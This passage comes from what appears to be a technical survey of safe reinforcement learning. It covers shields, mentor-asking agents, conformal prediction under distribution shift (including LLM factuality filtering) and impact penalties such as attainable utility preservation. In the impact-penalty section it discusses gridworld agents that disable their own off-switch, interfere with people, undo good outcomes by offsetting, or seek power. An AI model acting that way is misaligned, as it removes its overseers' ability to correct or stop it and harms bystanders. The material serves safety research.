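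The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, simple shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety. Robust shields met that level wherever the program could build them. With very few samples, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no policy qualified as safe. As samples accumulated, the robust shields allowed more actions, and their rewards approached those of a shield with the true probabilities.

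The safety results are imprecise because Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used only 15 evaluation episodes and three random seeds, and a single unsafe episode in 15 changes the measured rate by almost 7 percentage points. The robust shields also had correct information about either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. The model could omit an event rarer than the supplied minimum. An experimenter could test this by adding one harmful transition and lowering its probability in steps below the minimum.

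In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) built shields while the agent was still learning. They also varied how many steps the shield looks ahead, another constant the user must supply. In their crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity environment, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table gives the chance that the final policy has an unsafe episode, averaged over 100 repetitions, with θ at 5 percent.

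| Steps ahead | Unsafe, crossroads | Unsafe, gravity | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 12 | 40.1% | 33.3% | 23.16 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 150 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 3.81 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

The same error in the same method causes abrupt degradation in one environment and what looks like graceful degradation in the other. At the crossroads, a shield that looks 75 steps ahead is no better than one that looks 6 steps ahead, because the danger comes within range only after the agent has chosen its road. The harm probably registers only near the end of the road. If the risk were the same at every step, the cumulative risk would pass 5 percent within about 11 steps, and a look-ahead of 12 would have been enough.

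In the gravity environment, each extra step of look-ahead reveals a little more of the risk. The smooth decline could still be an effect of averaging. With a look-ahead of 6, about half the policies may have failed nearly every time. This is plausible because without a shield, 99.2 percent of the agent's episodes were unsafe. Publishing the 100 individual results would settle the question. In the other three environments, which included an aircraft avoiding a collision, look-ahead length made little difference to safety.

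A cautious model doesn't always produce a safer policy either. In the aircraft environment, updating the shield every 250 episodes gave an unsafe rate of 12.9 percent, compared with 7.0 percent for updates every 2,000 episodes. Brorholt and colleagues explain that routes the agent has seldom tried look dangerous because their intervals are wide, so the agent stays on a familiar route that may be riskier. In the gravity environment, updating every 250 episodes instead gave an unsafe rate of zero but a negative reward, while updating every 2,000 gave an unsafe rate of 8.2 percent and the highest reward. The agent also ignored the shield for the 5 percent of training steps in which it explored at random, because it otherwise learned too little about the environment.

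Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) report better results when the environment changes. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, they observed that their shield coped with differences between simulation and reality in gridworlds without further training. Its safety guarantee still depends on having a safe simulation of the environment, so the size of those differences matters as much as the result.

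### Asking a mentor for help

A shield needs a model of the danger in advance. An agent without such a model can ask a mentor, such as a human supervisor, what to do in unfamiliar situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut and others, observes that most learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. Trial-and-error algorithms essentially try every behaviour, which is unacceptable if any behaviour causes irreparable harm. The paper looks for conditions under which an agent that can ask for help provably avoids such harm.

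The safety guarantee for an agent that asks a mentor for help depends on the mentor's reliability. If the agent asks 100 questions and each answer has an independent 0.01 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, the total risk is 1 percent. If the chance per answer is 0.1 percent, the total is 9.5 percent, and at 1 percent it is 63 percent. For random errors like these, the total risk is nearly proportional to the chance per answer when that chance is small. Systematic errors could be worse, because an agent that applies an answer to similar situations repeats the mentor's mistake without asking again. An experimenter should therefore test both kinds of error at the same overall rate.

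In 2020, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent that considers many possible models of the world. It judges each plan by the worst result predicted by any model it still finds plausible, and it can leave a decision to a mentor. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to cause certain events that have never happened before. The proof assumes, in essence, that the agent's set of models includes the true one.

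Even a slight violation of this assumption can cause serious harm. For example, suppose an agent has two models of a bridge, one in which it never collapses and one in which it collapses on 10 percent of crossings. The agent starts with equal confidence in both and ignores any model whose probability drops below 1 percent. The real bridge collapses on 0.1 percent of crossings. After the mentor has crossed safely 50 times, the agent's probability for the dangerous model is about 0.5 percent, so the agent ignores that model and starts crossing alone. Over 1,000 crossings, the risk of a collapse is 63 percent, although the model the agent relies on is wrong by only 0.1 percentage points.

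If the set had included a model with the true collapse rate, 50 safe crossings would hardly have counted against it, and the agent would have kept taking the danger into account. A test could start with the true model in the set, then remove it and move the nearest remaining model further away in small steps. The experimenter would have to let the agent act for a long time after it stops asking, because the risk of a collapse in the first 100 crossings of this example is less than 10 percent.

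## Conformal methods when the data shift

The pessimistic agent on the bridge failed because its set of models didn't include the true one. Conformal prediction doesn't need a correct model. It turns the output of any predictive model into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent, but it assumes that the cases the designers collected are like those that come up in use.

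### How split conformal prediction works

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the early 2000s. In its most common form, split conformal prediction, the designers hold some data back from training and use it to see how wrong the model tends to be. Suppose a model predicts how many minutes a delivery will take, and the designers accept an error rate of α:

1. They set aside n past deliveries that the model never trained on. These are the calibration cases.
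2. They give each one a score, which here is the size of the model's error in minutes.
3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new delivery, they report every time whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 12 minutes and the model predicts 40 minutes, the reported range is 28 to 52 minutes. For an image classifier, the score could be one minus the probability the model gives to a label, and the prediction set would contain every label with a low enough score.

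The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that the n calibration cases and the new case are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the argument is short:

1. The order carries no information, so the new score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to (n + 1)-th among all the scores.
2. The new score is within the threshold exactly when its rank is k or lower.
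3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the right answer, is therefore 90/100 in the example. The proof doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model makes large errors during calibration, so its ranges are wide.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new cases. With one particular set of 99 deliveries, long-run coverage typically differs from 90 percent by about 3 points. An experimenter should therefore repeat the control in which the assumptions hold with many calibration sets before attributing a small shortfall to a violated assumption.

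### How much coverage a shift can cost

The usual way to measure a shift is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. A fair coin and one that lands heads 60 percent of the time are 0.1 apart.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, used this distance to bound the coverage gap, which is how far coverage falls below 1 − α. Let R(Z) be the list of all n + 1 scores with the new case last, and let R(Zⁱ) be the list after the new case and calibration case i swap places. Then

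$$\text{coverage gap} \leq \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{TV}\left(R(Z),\,R(Z^i)\right).$$

One way to see why is to call a score high if it isn't among the k smallest of the n + 1:

1. The prediction set misses when the new case's score is high. This is as likely as finding a high score in position i of the swapped list, because that is where the new case now sits.
2. The probability of a high score in position i of the original list differs from this by at most the total variation distance.
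3. At most a share α of the positions in any list can hold high scores. Averaging over all positions therefore limits the chance of a miss to α plus the average distance.

In the proof, a violation of exchangeability adds a gap to the bound on the error rate, so coverage should degrade gradually as the violation grows. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two cases doesn't change their joint distribution, and the gap is zero.

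For independent cases, Barber and colleagues show that each distance in the sum is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of calibration case i and the new case. If the calibration cases also all come from one distribution, coverage can fall by at most d, as Correia and Louizos (2025) note in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*.

### A shift in the scores and a choice among cases

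Suppose the scores follow a standard normal distribution during calibration. With a large calibration set and a 90 percent target, the threshold is 1.28. The table shows what happens if the cases then get harder, so that the mean score rises but the spread stays the same.

| Rise in mean score | Actual coverage | Distance d | Lower limit from 90% − d | Lower limit from 90% − (2d − d²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
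| 0 | 90% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 0.20 | 70% | 54% |
| 1 | 61% | 0.38 | 52% | 28% |
| 2 | 24% | 0.68 | 22% | 0% |

This is a natural violation, and coverage falls smoothly as the shift grows. As with the flood estimates, the error can also be in the opposite direction. If the mean score had fallen by 1, coverage would have risen to 99 percent.

The same shift multiplies the error rate by more when the guarantee is stricter. With a 90 percent target, a rise of 1 increases the error rate from 10 to 39 percent, about fourfold. With a 99.9 percent target, it increases the error rate from 0.1 to 1.8 percent, about eighteenfold.

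Image classifiers show a similar decline. Correia and Louizos calibrated one on clean images and tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, at five levels of severity. The target was 90 percent coverage, but average coverage was 78.7 percent at severity 1, 58.7 percent at severity 3 and 29.8 percent at severity 5. The prediction sets held about three labels at every severity, so a user who saw only the sets could not have told that they had become unreliable.

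Selection also breaks the guarantee. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of k independent cases, the set for that case contains the right answer only if the sets for all k cases do. Coverage is therefore 0.9ᵏ, which is 81 percent for two cases, 59 percent for five, 35 percent for ten and 12 percent for twenty. The cases haven't changed, so an auditor who checked a random sample would still find 90 percent coverage. Picking the highest-scoring of ten cases is about as large a violation as a rise of 2 in the mean, with total variation distances of 0.70 and 0.68 respectively.

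Real optimisers seldom target the model's errors directly. If an optimiser chooses for a reason unrelated to the errors, coverage stays at 90 percent. But an optimiser that chooses the action with the best predicted outcome tends to pick cases where the prediction is too optimistic, as with the best-of-N selection described earlier. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) warn that, for this reason, using conformal prediction sets to select a policy voids the sets' coverage guarantee.

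Designers who know k can compensate by requiring higher coverage on each case. Coverage of 98.95 percent per case keeps the worst of ten at 90 percent, and reaching it takes at least 95 calibration cases. For an optimiser that searches thousands of options, the required coverage per case is so close to 100 percent that few calibration sets are large enough.

### Filtering a language model's claims

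In 2024 Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to the factual claims in a language model's answer. A program splits the answer into claims, a scorer rates each one, and a filter removes those that score at or below a threshold. For each calibration question, the designers find the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims, and they set the filter's threshold to the usual quantile of these values. If the questions are exchangeable, the claims left in a new answer are all true with probability at least 1 − α.

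In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) broke the assumption by calibrating on claims from a different model than the one being tested. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, the model is given reference text to use in its answer. They tested three small models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M, on biographies, mathematics problems and real search queries. They set one threshold using 50 examples of claims that GPT-4 had written. For a control that met the assumption, they set another using 50 questions that the tested model itself had answered. Some scorers were language models that rated their confidence in each claim. Others were much smaller entailment models, which judge whether the reference text supports the claim.

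Factuality could fall below the target on GPT-4's claims, especially when the target was high. Chen and colleagues plot the shortfalls without stating their sizes, but describe the one in mathematics as significant. Some entailment scorers stayed on target with Qwen3-4B, but the filter removed many true claims along with the false ones. The same scorers did worse with Llama, so their robustness depended on both the scorer and the model.

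However, the labeller changed along with the source of the claims. People had labelled GPT-4's claims as true or false, while GPT-5-nano labelled the test claims. In a check on 200 claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with each of two human annotators about 77 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from the change of labeller. The calibration sets were also small. With 50 questions and a 90 percent target, coverage typically varies by about 4 points from one calibration set to another, even when every assumption holds.

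In a second test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims in each answer with plausible false ones. Factuality dropped sharply as that percentage rose. The drop may be steep partly because the score counts a whole answer as wrong if even one false claim survives, so it would help to also plot the share of false claims that survive.

Chen and colleagues then also added false claims to the calibration data. When 25 percent of the test claims were false replacements, calibrating on data with 10 percent false replacements left factuality far below the target, and raising that share to 25 percent brought factuality back to the target. But the resulting threshold was stricter and left many answers empty, and an empty answer counts as factual. If 60 percent of answers are empty and a quarter of the rest contain a false claim, the filter still meets a 90 percent target.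 They therefore recommend also reporting the share of answers that aren't empty and the factuality of those answers.

An experimenter could create a violation of known size by replacing a share v of the test questions with questions from another source. Even if the method fails on every new question, coverage can't fall below 0.9(1 − v), or 81 percent when v is 0.1. If the experimenter instead puts false claims into every answer, coverage has no such floor, because every test case changes.

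### Sets of evidence for and against a claim

*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) uses conformal prediction to find evidence for a person to inspect. For each claim, the method returns one set of passages that may support it and another of passages that may refute it. If the search has found a passage that truly supports the claim, the method guarantees that the supporting set includes at least one such passage. A matching guarantee covers the refuting set.

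On VitaminC, a collection of claims paired with conflicting versions of Wikipedia paragraphs, coverage with a 90 percent target was 92.1 percent for support and 92.9 percent for refutation. With a weaker scorer, support coverage was 87.7 percent, the average supporting set grew from 3.3 to 6.7 passages, and the method's accuracy in judging the claims fell from 90 to 52 percent. Jenkins and Cardei recalibrated after changing the scorer, so exchangeability still held and, under the theorem, coverage should hold too. The test therefore doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who changed the source of the claims between calibration and use.

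Irrelevant passages didn't lower coverage either, and they couldn't have, because adding a passage to the pool neither removes the right one nor changes its score. The guarantee only requires the set to contain one good passage. Distractors can still cause a factuality filter to fail, because it must exclude every false claim.

Changing the dataset did break exchangeability. The other dataset was FEVER, which also checks claims against Wikipedia.

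| Calibrated on | Tested on | Support coverage (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | VitaminC | 91.9% |
| VitaminC | FEVER | 93.5% |
| FEVER | VitaminC | 77.9% |
| FEVER | FEVER | 83.3% |

The thresholds explain why the two transfers went in opposite directions. Calibration on VitaminC admits any passage that the scorer gives at least an 8 percent chance of supporting the claim, while calibration on FEVER requires about 60 percent. The looser threshold is safe on FEVER, but the stricter one misses much of the evidence on VitaminC.

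The last row fell short by almost 7 points, even though it looks like a control that meets the proof's assumptions. For refutation at an 80 percent target, the shortfall within FEVER was 12.7 points, the largest in the paper. When Jenkins and Cardei shuffled the claims, support coverage rose to 88.6 percent on average over five draws. The order of the data had therefore mattered, probably because claims about the same Wikipedia page were close together. Completely mixing the calibration and test claims should have raised the average to at least 90 percent, so the two groups probably still differed in some way.

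In a small trial of a complete system, another assumption, that the search finds a supporting passage, failed far more often. The search found none for 176 of 194 claims, so the guarantee for support didn't apply to them. For 17 of the other 18, the supporting set included a good passage. But the system didn't abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search had found no evidence in either direction.

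### Reweighting the calibration data

If designers know how the cases have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this restores coverage under covariate shift, in which some inputs become more common and others less, but the right answer for a given input stays the same. Each case's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how often such an input occurs now divided by how often it occurred during calibration.

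Designers usually have to estimate this ratio, and the estimate is worst when the shift is large. Even with the exact ratio, a large shift leaves little usable data. If the inputs have one normally distributed feature and its mean moves by two standard deviations, 300 weighted calibration cases carry about as much information as five or six ordinary ones. Correia and Louizos compared estimated ratios with their own method on ImageNet-C. Each cell gives the coverage and, in brackets, the average number of labels in a set.

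| Calibration | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no correction | 78.7% (3) | 58.7% (3) | 29.8% (3) |
| Estimated likelihood ratios | 84.0% (5) | 71.7% (13) | 48.2% (29) |
| Optimal transport | 94.8% (29) | 93.5% (123) | 84.0% (266) |
| Labelled images with the same corruption | 89.8% (11) | 89.9% (80) | 89.7% (339) |

The last row is the control, and it reached the target coverage at every severity. Its sets for badly corrupted images held about a third of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, so restoring coverage doesn't make the classifier useful again.

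The method in the third row learns its weights from 300 unlabelled images of the new kind. Optimal transport measures how far one set of scores has to move to match another, and Correia and Louizos use this distance to bound the coverage gap, averaged over all possible coverage targets. The true scores of the new images are unknown without labels, but the classifier assigns a score to every possible label, so the true score must lie between the lowest and the highest of these, which gives a valid but loose bound. The version in the table uses a narrower range, which contained the true scores in most of their tests but isn't guaranteed to. Because the bound is an average over targets, it also doesn't guarantee coverage at the 90 percent target. Correia and Louizos warn that the learned weights can be worse than none when there is little or no shift.

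Barber and colleagues use weights that the designers fix in advance, such as weights that count recent cases more. If the distribution moves by a total variation distance of at most 0.0001 from each case to the next, their bound for 1,000 independent, equally weighted cases allows coverage to fall 10 points below the target. If each case counts 1 percent less than the one after it, the possible loss is 2 points, but the weights add up to only about 100 cases. If each counts 10 percent less, a method with a 90 percent target always gives an infinitely wide range. On records of electricity use in Australia, coverage fell far below 90 percent for a long stretch with ordinary conformal prediction but stayed near the target with the weighted version. The weights do not reduce coverage when the data are exchangeable, but they help only if the designers have guessed correctly which cases are most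 like the next one.

### Using the model's own labels

Designers can also calibrate on new, unlabelled cases by treating the model's predictions as the right answers. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, proved that coverage is then at least

$$1-\alpha-\ell-L\rho.$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss on the original data, which counts both wrong answers and narrowly right ones. L limits how quickly the classifier's margin can change as an image changes, and ρ is the average distance that images of each class have moved. With an 80 percent target, ℓ = 0.1 and Lρ = 0.15, the bound is 55 percent. The bound falls linearly as the shift grows, but it is below the target even with no shift. The proof also assumes that each class is as common after the shift as before it.

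In its basic form, the method hardly helps. A prediction set never contains more than one label unless the threshold is infinite or there is a tie, so coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. When Siahkali and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, coverage fell from 70 to 29 percent with the method and from 76 to 30 percent without any correction.

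The improved version gives random labels to images the classifier is unsure about. Random labels mostly have high scores, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. Coverage on CIFAR-10 was 90, 91 and 78 percent at three increasing noise levels, and the average set held up to five of the ten labels. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, coverage was 90 percent at the lowest noise level reported but only 53 percent at the highest. This version never covers less than the basic one, but it is not guaranteed to reach the target coverage.

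### Adjusting the error rate during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, drops the assumption about the data and requires feedback instead. After each prediction, the program learns whether the set contained the right answer. It then updates the error rate α_t that it uses for the next set:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where e_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger.

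Adding up T updates shows that the average error differs from α by (α₁ − α_{T+1})/(γT). This difference approaches zero as T grows, because α_t never moves far outside the range from 0 to 1. If α_t falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so the next update raises α_t; if α_t exceeds 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. With γ = 0.01 and a 90 percent target, the average error rate is within about 1 point of 10 percent after 10,000 predictions for any sequence of data, but it may still be 9 points off after 1,000.

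However, the errors can come in runs. If α_t is 0.1 when the data suddenly shift, there can be 12 misses in a row before the set grows to include everything. After 400 successes in a row, α_t has risen to 0.5, and the same shift can cause 56 misses. SAFE-BOCP, the safe optimisation method from the previous section, has the same weakness, so neither method suits tasks where a single miss is irreversible. Adaptive conformal inference also can't work where misses go undetected, because every update depends on knowing whether the last set missed.

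### Shift that the agent causes

A controller can invalidate its own calibration by acting on it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a system that must keep its position x at or above zero and starts between 0 and 1. The engineers' model has the direction of the control backwards, so a positive push, which should raise x, lowers it.

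During calibration, a fixed policy applies a small negative push, which raises x and keeps the system safe every time. The engineers measure the model's error on these runs, take the 90 percent quantile as a safety margin, and build a controller that allows for errors of that size. With the paper's numbers, the margin is about 1.34. To satisfy it, the controller applies a positive push several times stronger than any in the calibration runs. The model's error is proportional to the push, so it now exceeds the margin, and x falls below zero in every run. The system therefore always fails despite the nominal 90 percent guarantee, and a wider margin would only have made the controller push harder in the wrong direction.

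Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues fix this by changing the controller in small steps and collecting new calibration data after each. Each new margin must cover the latest measured error plus the most that the error could grow because of the policy change. A constant κ limits this growth per unit of change in the margin. If the current margin is 1 and the measured error is 1.1, the next margin is 1.125 when κ = 0.2 and 2 when κ = 0.9. Their explicit update formula does not work at κ = 1. Engineers have to derive κ from limits on how sharply the true system responds, and they may get it wrong, as with the norm in SafeOpt. κ can also grow exponentially with the length of a run.

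Prinster and colleagues' conformal policy control takes advantage of the fact that an agent knows the probabilities of its own actions. It starts from a safe policy whose rate of harm is already acceptable and an optimised policy that nobody has tested. It then caps how much more often the agent may take any action than the safe policy does:

1. For each action, take the smaller of its probability under the optimised policy and β times its probability under the safe one. Rescale the results to add up to one.
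2. Estimate the risk of this mixed policy from the safe policy's past results, weighting each result by how much more or less often the mixed policy would take that action.
3. Add an allowance for the next, unseen case.
4. Raise β from a very small value and stop before the estimated risk first exceeds the limit.

Suppose the safe policy takes action A 90 percent of the time and action B 10 percent, while the optimised policy takes B 80 percent of the time. A causes harm in 2 percent of cases and B in 30 percent. With plenty of data and a 10 percent limit on harm, β is 0.8. The agent then takes B about 29 percent of the time, and the risk of harm is exactly 10 percent.

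The procedure checks every smaller β before accepting a larger one, which avoids the bias of estimating the risk of many policies and picking the boldest that looks safe. The theorem limits expected harm to slightly more than α. The excess depends on how much β would change if one calibration case were different, and at α = 0.1 an average relative change of 5 percent adds up to 4.5 points. The theorem also assumes exact weights, but calculating them for long runs requires too much computation, so the program approximates them.

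In an experiment on designing sequences that resemble biological molecules, more than 80 percent of an uncontrolled model's proposals were soon infeasible. Conformal policy control limited this share, and with moderately loose limits it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled model, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

The weights correct only for changes in the agent's behaviour. If the surroundings change so that B does harm in 60 percent of cases, the agent's risk rises from 10 to 19 percent. The safe policy's risk rises only from 4.8 to 7.8 percent, so an operator who kept monitoring the old policy would see its risk stay within the limit. Prinster and colleagues say that designers may have to recalibrate if the situations the agent meets begin to shift. Their three main experiments didn't include such a shift. A test could keep β fixed and raise the harm from B in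 steps, and in this example the agent's risk would grow in proportion.

### When a subgroup loses coverage

Even when the data are exchangeable, the guarantee applies only to average coverage. Suppose that 10 percent of a system's users ask harder questions, with scores that average 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else's. A single threshold that gives 90 percent coverage overall covers 94 percent of the majority's questions and 53 percent of the minority's. If the minority later grows to half of all users, the same threshold gives 73 percent coverage overall, even if neither group's questions change.

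Average coverage can also hide a real shift. If a group that makes up 2 percent of cases goes from 90 percent coverage to none, overall coverage falls to 88.2 percent. With 99 calibration cases, a change of that size is within the ordinary variation between calibration sets.

The standard remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, sets a separate threshold for each group and assumes exchangeability only within groups. Jenkins and Cardei tried this on FEVER after seeing the shortfall. They grouped claims by the first letter of the Wikipedia page's title and gave each group with at least 30 calibration cases its own threshold. Support coverage rose from 83.3 to 86.9 percent with a 90 percent target, and from 91.4 to 94.6 percent with a 95 percent target.

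The groups can't be too small. A group needs at least 9 calibration cases to get a finite threshold at 90 percent coverage, and at least 99 at 99 percent. Even with 30 cases and a 90 percent target, a group's coverage typically varies by about 5 percentage points. The designers also have to know which groups matter. To test for a group they haven't thought of, an experimenter could shift one small cluster of cases at a time, leave the rest unchanged, and plot that cluster's coverage separately.

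## Impact penalties when the baseline or the evaluators are wrong

Conformal methods limit how often a system makes a mistake, but someone has to define what counts as a mistake first. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone. If they reward it for carrying a box across a room and don't mention the vase in its way, it may knock the vase over. A side effect is damage like this, which the task doesn't require and the reward doesn't count. Impact penalties discourage side effects in general by lowering the agent's reward when its actions change its surroundings too much.

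### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It rests on the observation that damage usually changes what an agent could achieve later, whatever its goal. The designers pick some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could go on to collect for that goal after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

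$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers one of them to 4, so the fraction is 6/20, or 0.3. If walking round the vase reduces the task reward by 0.05, the robot spares the vase only when λ is above 1/6. A second threshold, at λ = 1, applies in environments where reaching the goal ends the episode. Nothing is attainable after the episode ends, so the fraction is 1. An agent that would earn 1 for finishing then gets 1 − λ, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

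Turner and colleagues proved only that, under standard conditions, an agent's learned estimates for its penalised reward converge with probability 1. They would converge even if the penalty caused harm. A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), shows that AUP penalises easily reversible actions only lightly. If auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.996, a goal can be worth up to 250, and moving between two states that the agent can reach from each other in one step changes that value by at most 1. Neither result limits the harm an agent does.

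Without such a limit, an experiment has no bound to test. AUP still informally assumes that doing nothing is a good baseline, that actions which set back the designers' true goal also set back the auxiliary goals, and that the penalty's weight suits the task. Experiments that change one of these assumptions at a time show which matter.

### Changing the baseline

Turner and colleagues ran versions of AUP in five gridworlds. The agent should avoid, respectively, pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet that is on its way to someone. At each step, the full version compares acting with doing nothing, and it looks nine steps ahead.

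| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Baseline is the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Baseline is never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Penalty only for decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No penalty at all | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

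The agent with no penalty passed the vase and pallet tests, so a penalty with the wrong baseline made the agent do harm it would not otherwise have done. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain both failures in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. An agent penalised for departures from the starting state has a reason to stop people from changing things, which the paper calls interference. In the paper's example, the agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer can eat it.

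This incentive disappears if the penalty compares the world with what it would have been had the agent never acted, because the customer eats the sushi in both cases. But this comparison creates an incentive for another behavior, called offsetting. For example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would have carried it to destruction. Since the vase breaks in the comparison world, the agent is penalized as long as the vase stays whole. It therefore collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt.

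The stepwise baseline penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, which removes the incentive to offset. However, it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the damage is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to simulate doing nothing for several steps from both the agent's current state and the baseline state, then compare the results. In the off-switch test, the agent without this look-ahead disabled the switch unless λ was above 1.

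The look-ahead length is another constant that can be too small, as it was for shields. Turner and colleagues found that its length made no difference as long as it covered the relevant events. If the damage happens after the simulation ends, the penalty may miss it completely, so performance could fall abruptly. A tester could check whether it does by lengthening the conveyor belt one square at a time. The published ablations can't show this because each one replaces one design with another and records only a pass or a fail.

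### Reachability and other people's options

Krakovna and colleagues' own measure, relative reachability, uses states in place of auxiliary goals. If R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, the penalty for being in s when the baseline is s′ is

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all |S| states. A simpler penalty asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after one broken vase, so breaking a hundred costs no more.

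The relative reachability penalty increases with damage, but by less each time. In a room with ten vases, there are 1,024 combinations of whole and broken vases, ignoring the robot's position. Breaking the first vase makes half of them unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25 and the tenth only 0.001, so a robot that has already broken several vases has little reason to spare the rest.

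Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests in Turner and colleagues' comparison. They attribute the failures to its baseline and to the fact that it counts only decreases. They expect it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted increases too. Staying switched on gives an agent more options, so a penalty only for lost options doesn't discourage it from disabling the off-switch. AUP penalises gains as well for this reason.

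*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) points out that both penalties protect the agent's own abilities. In one of its gridworlds, two agents share the only key to a workshop. A self-interested agent leaves with the key, and the other gets a reward of −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's to −33. The paper didn't run AUP in this world, but an AUP agent that could still do everything it wanted while holding the key would have little reason to return it.

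### Changing the auxiliary goals and the weight

In the gridworlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect with the crate. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) tested more directly whether preserving the ability to pursue some goals preserves it for others, and found that it doesn't do so reliably. The agent pursued its original goal for ten steps and then switched to one of 1,000 random goals that it had never seen. AUP did better than an agent without a penalty for 78 percent of the goals in the crate environment, but for only 49 percent in the environment with the person. AUP still did slightly better on average there, because its gains were sometimes large.

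Turner also formalized the problem as a game in which the agent learns its true goal only after a delay, but did not derive AUP as the game's solution. A related penalty solves the game if the agent has a fixed chance p of learning the goal at each step. The penalty's weight is p/(1 − p), or about 0.11 when p is 0.1. The thesis states that this weight grows without limit as p approaches zero, but it shrinks to zero, so an agent that expects to learn its goal late should be less cautious.

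The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing some patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns. The experiments compared against PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
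|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than PPO's |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

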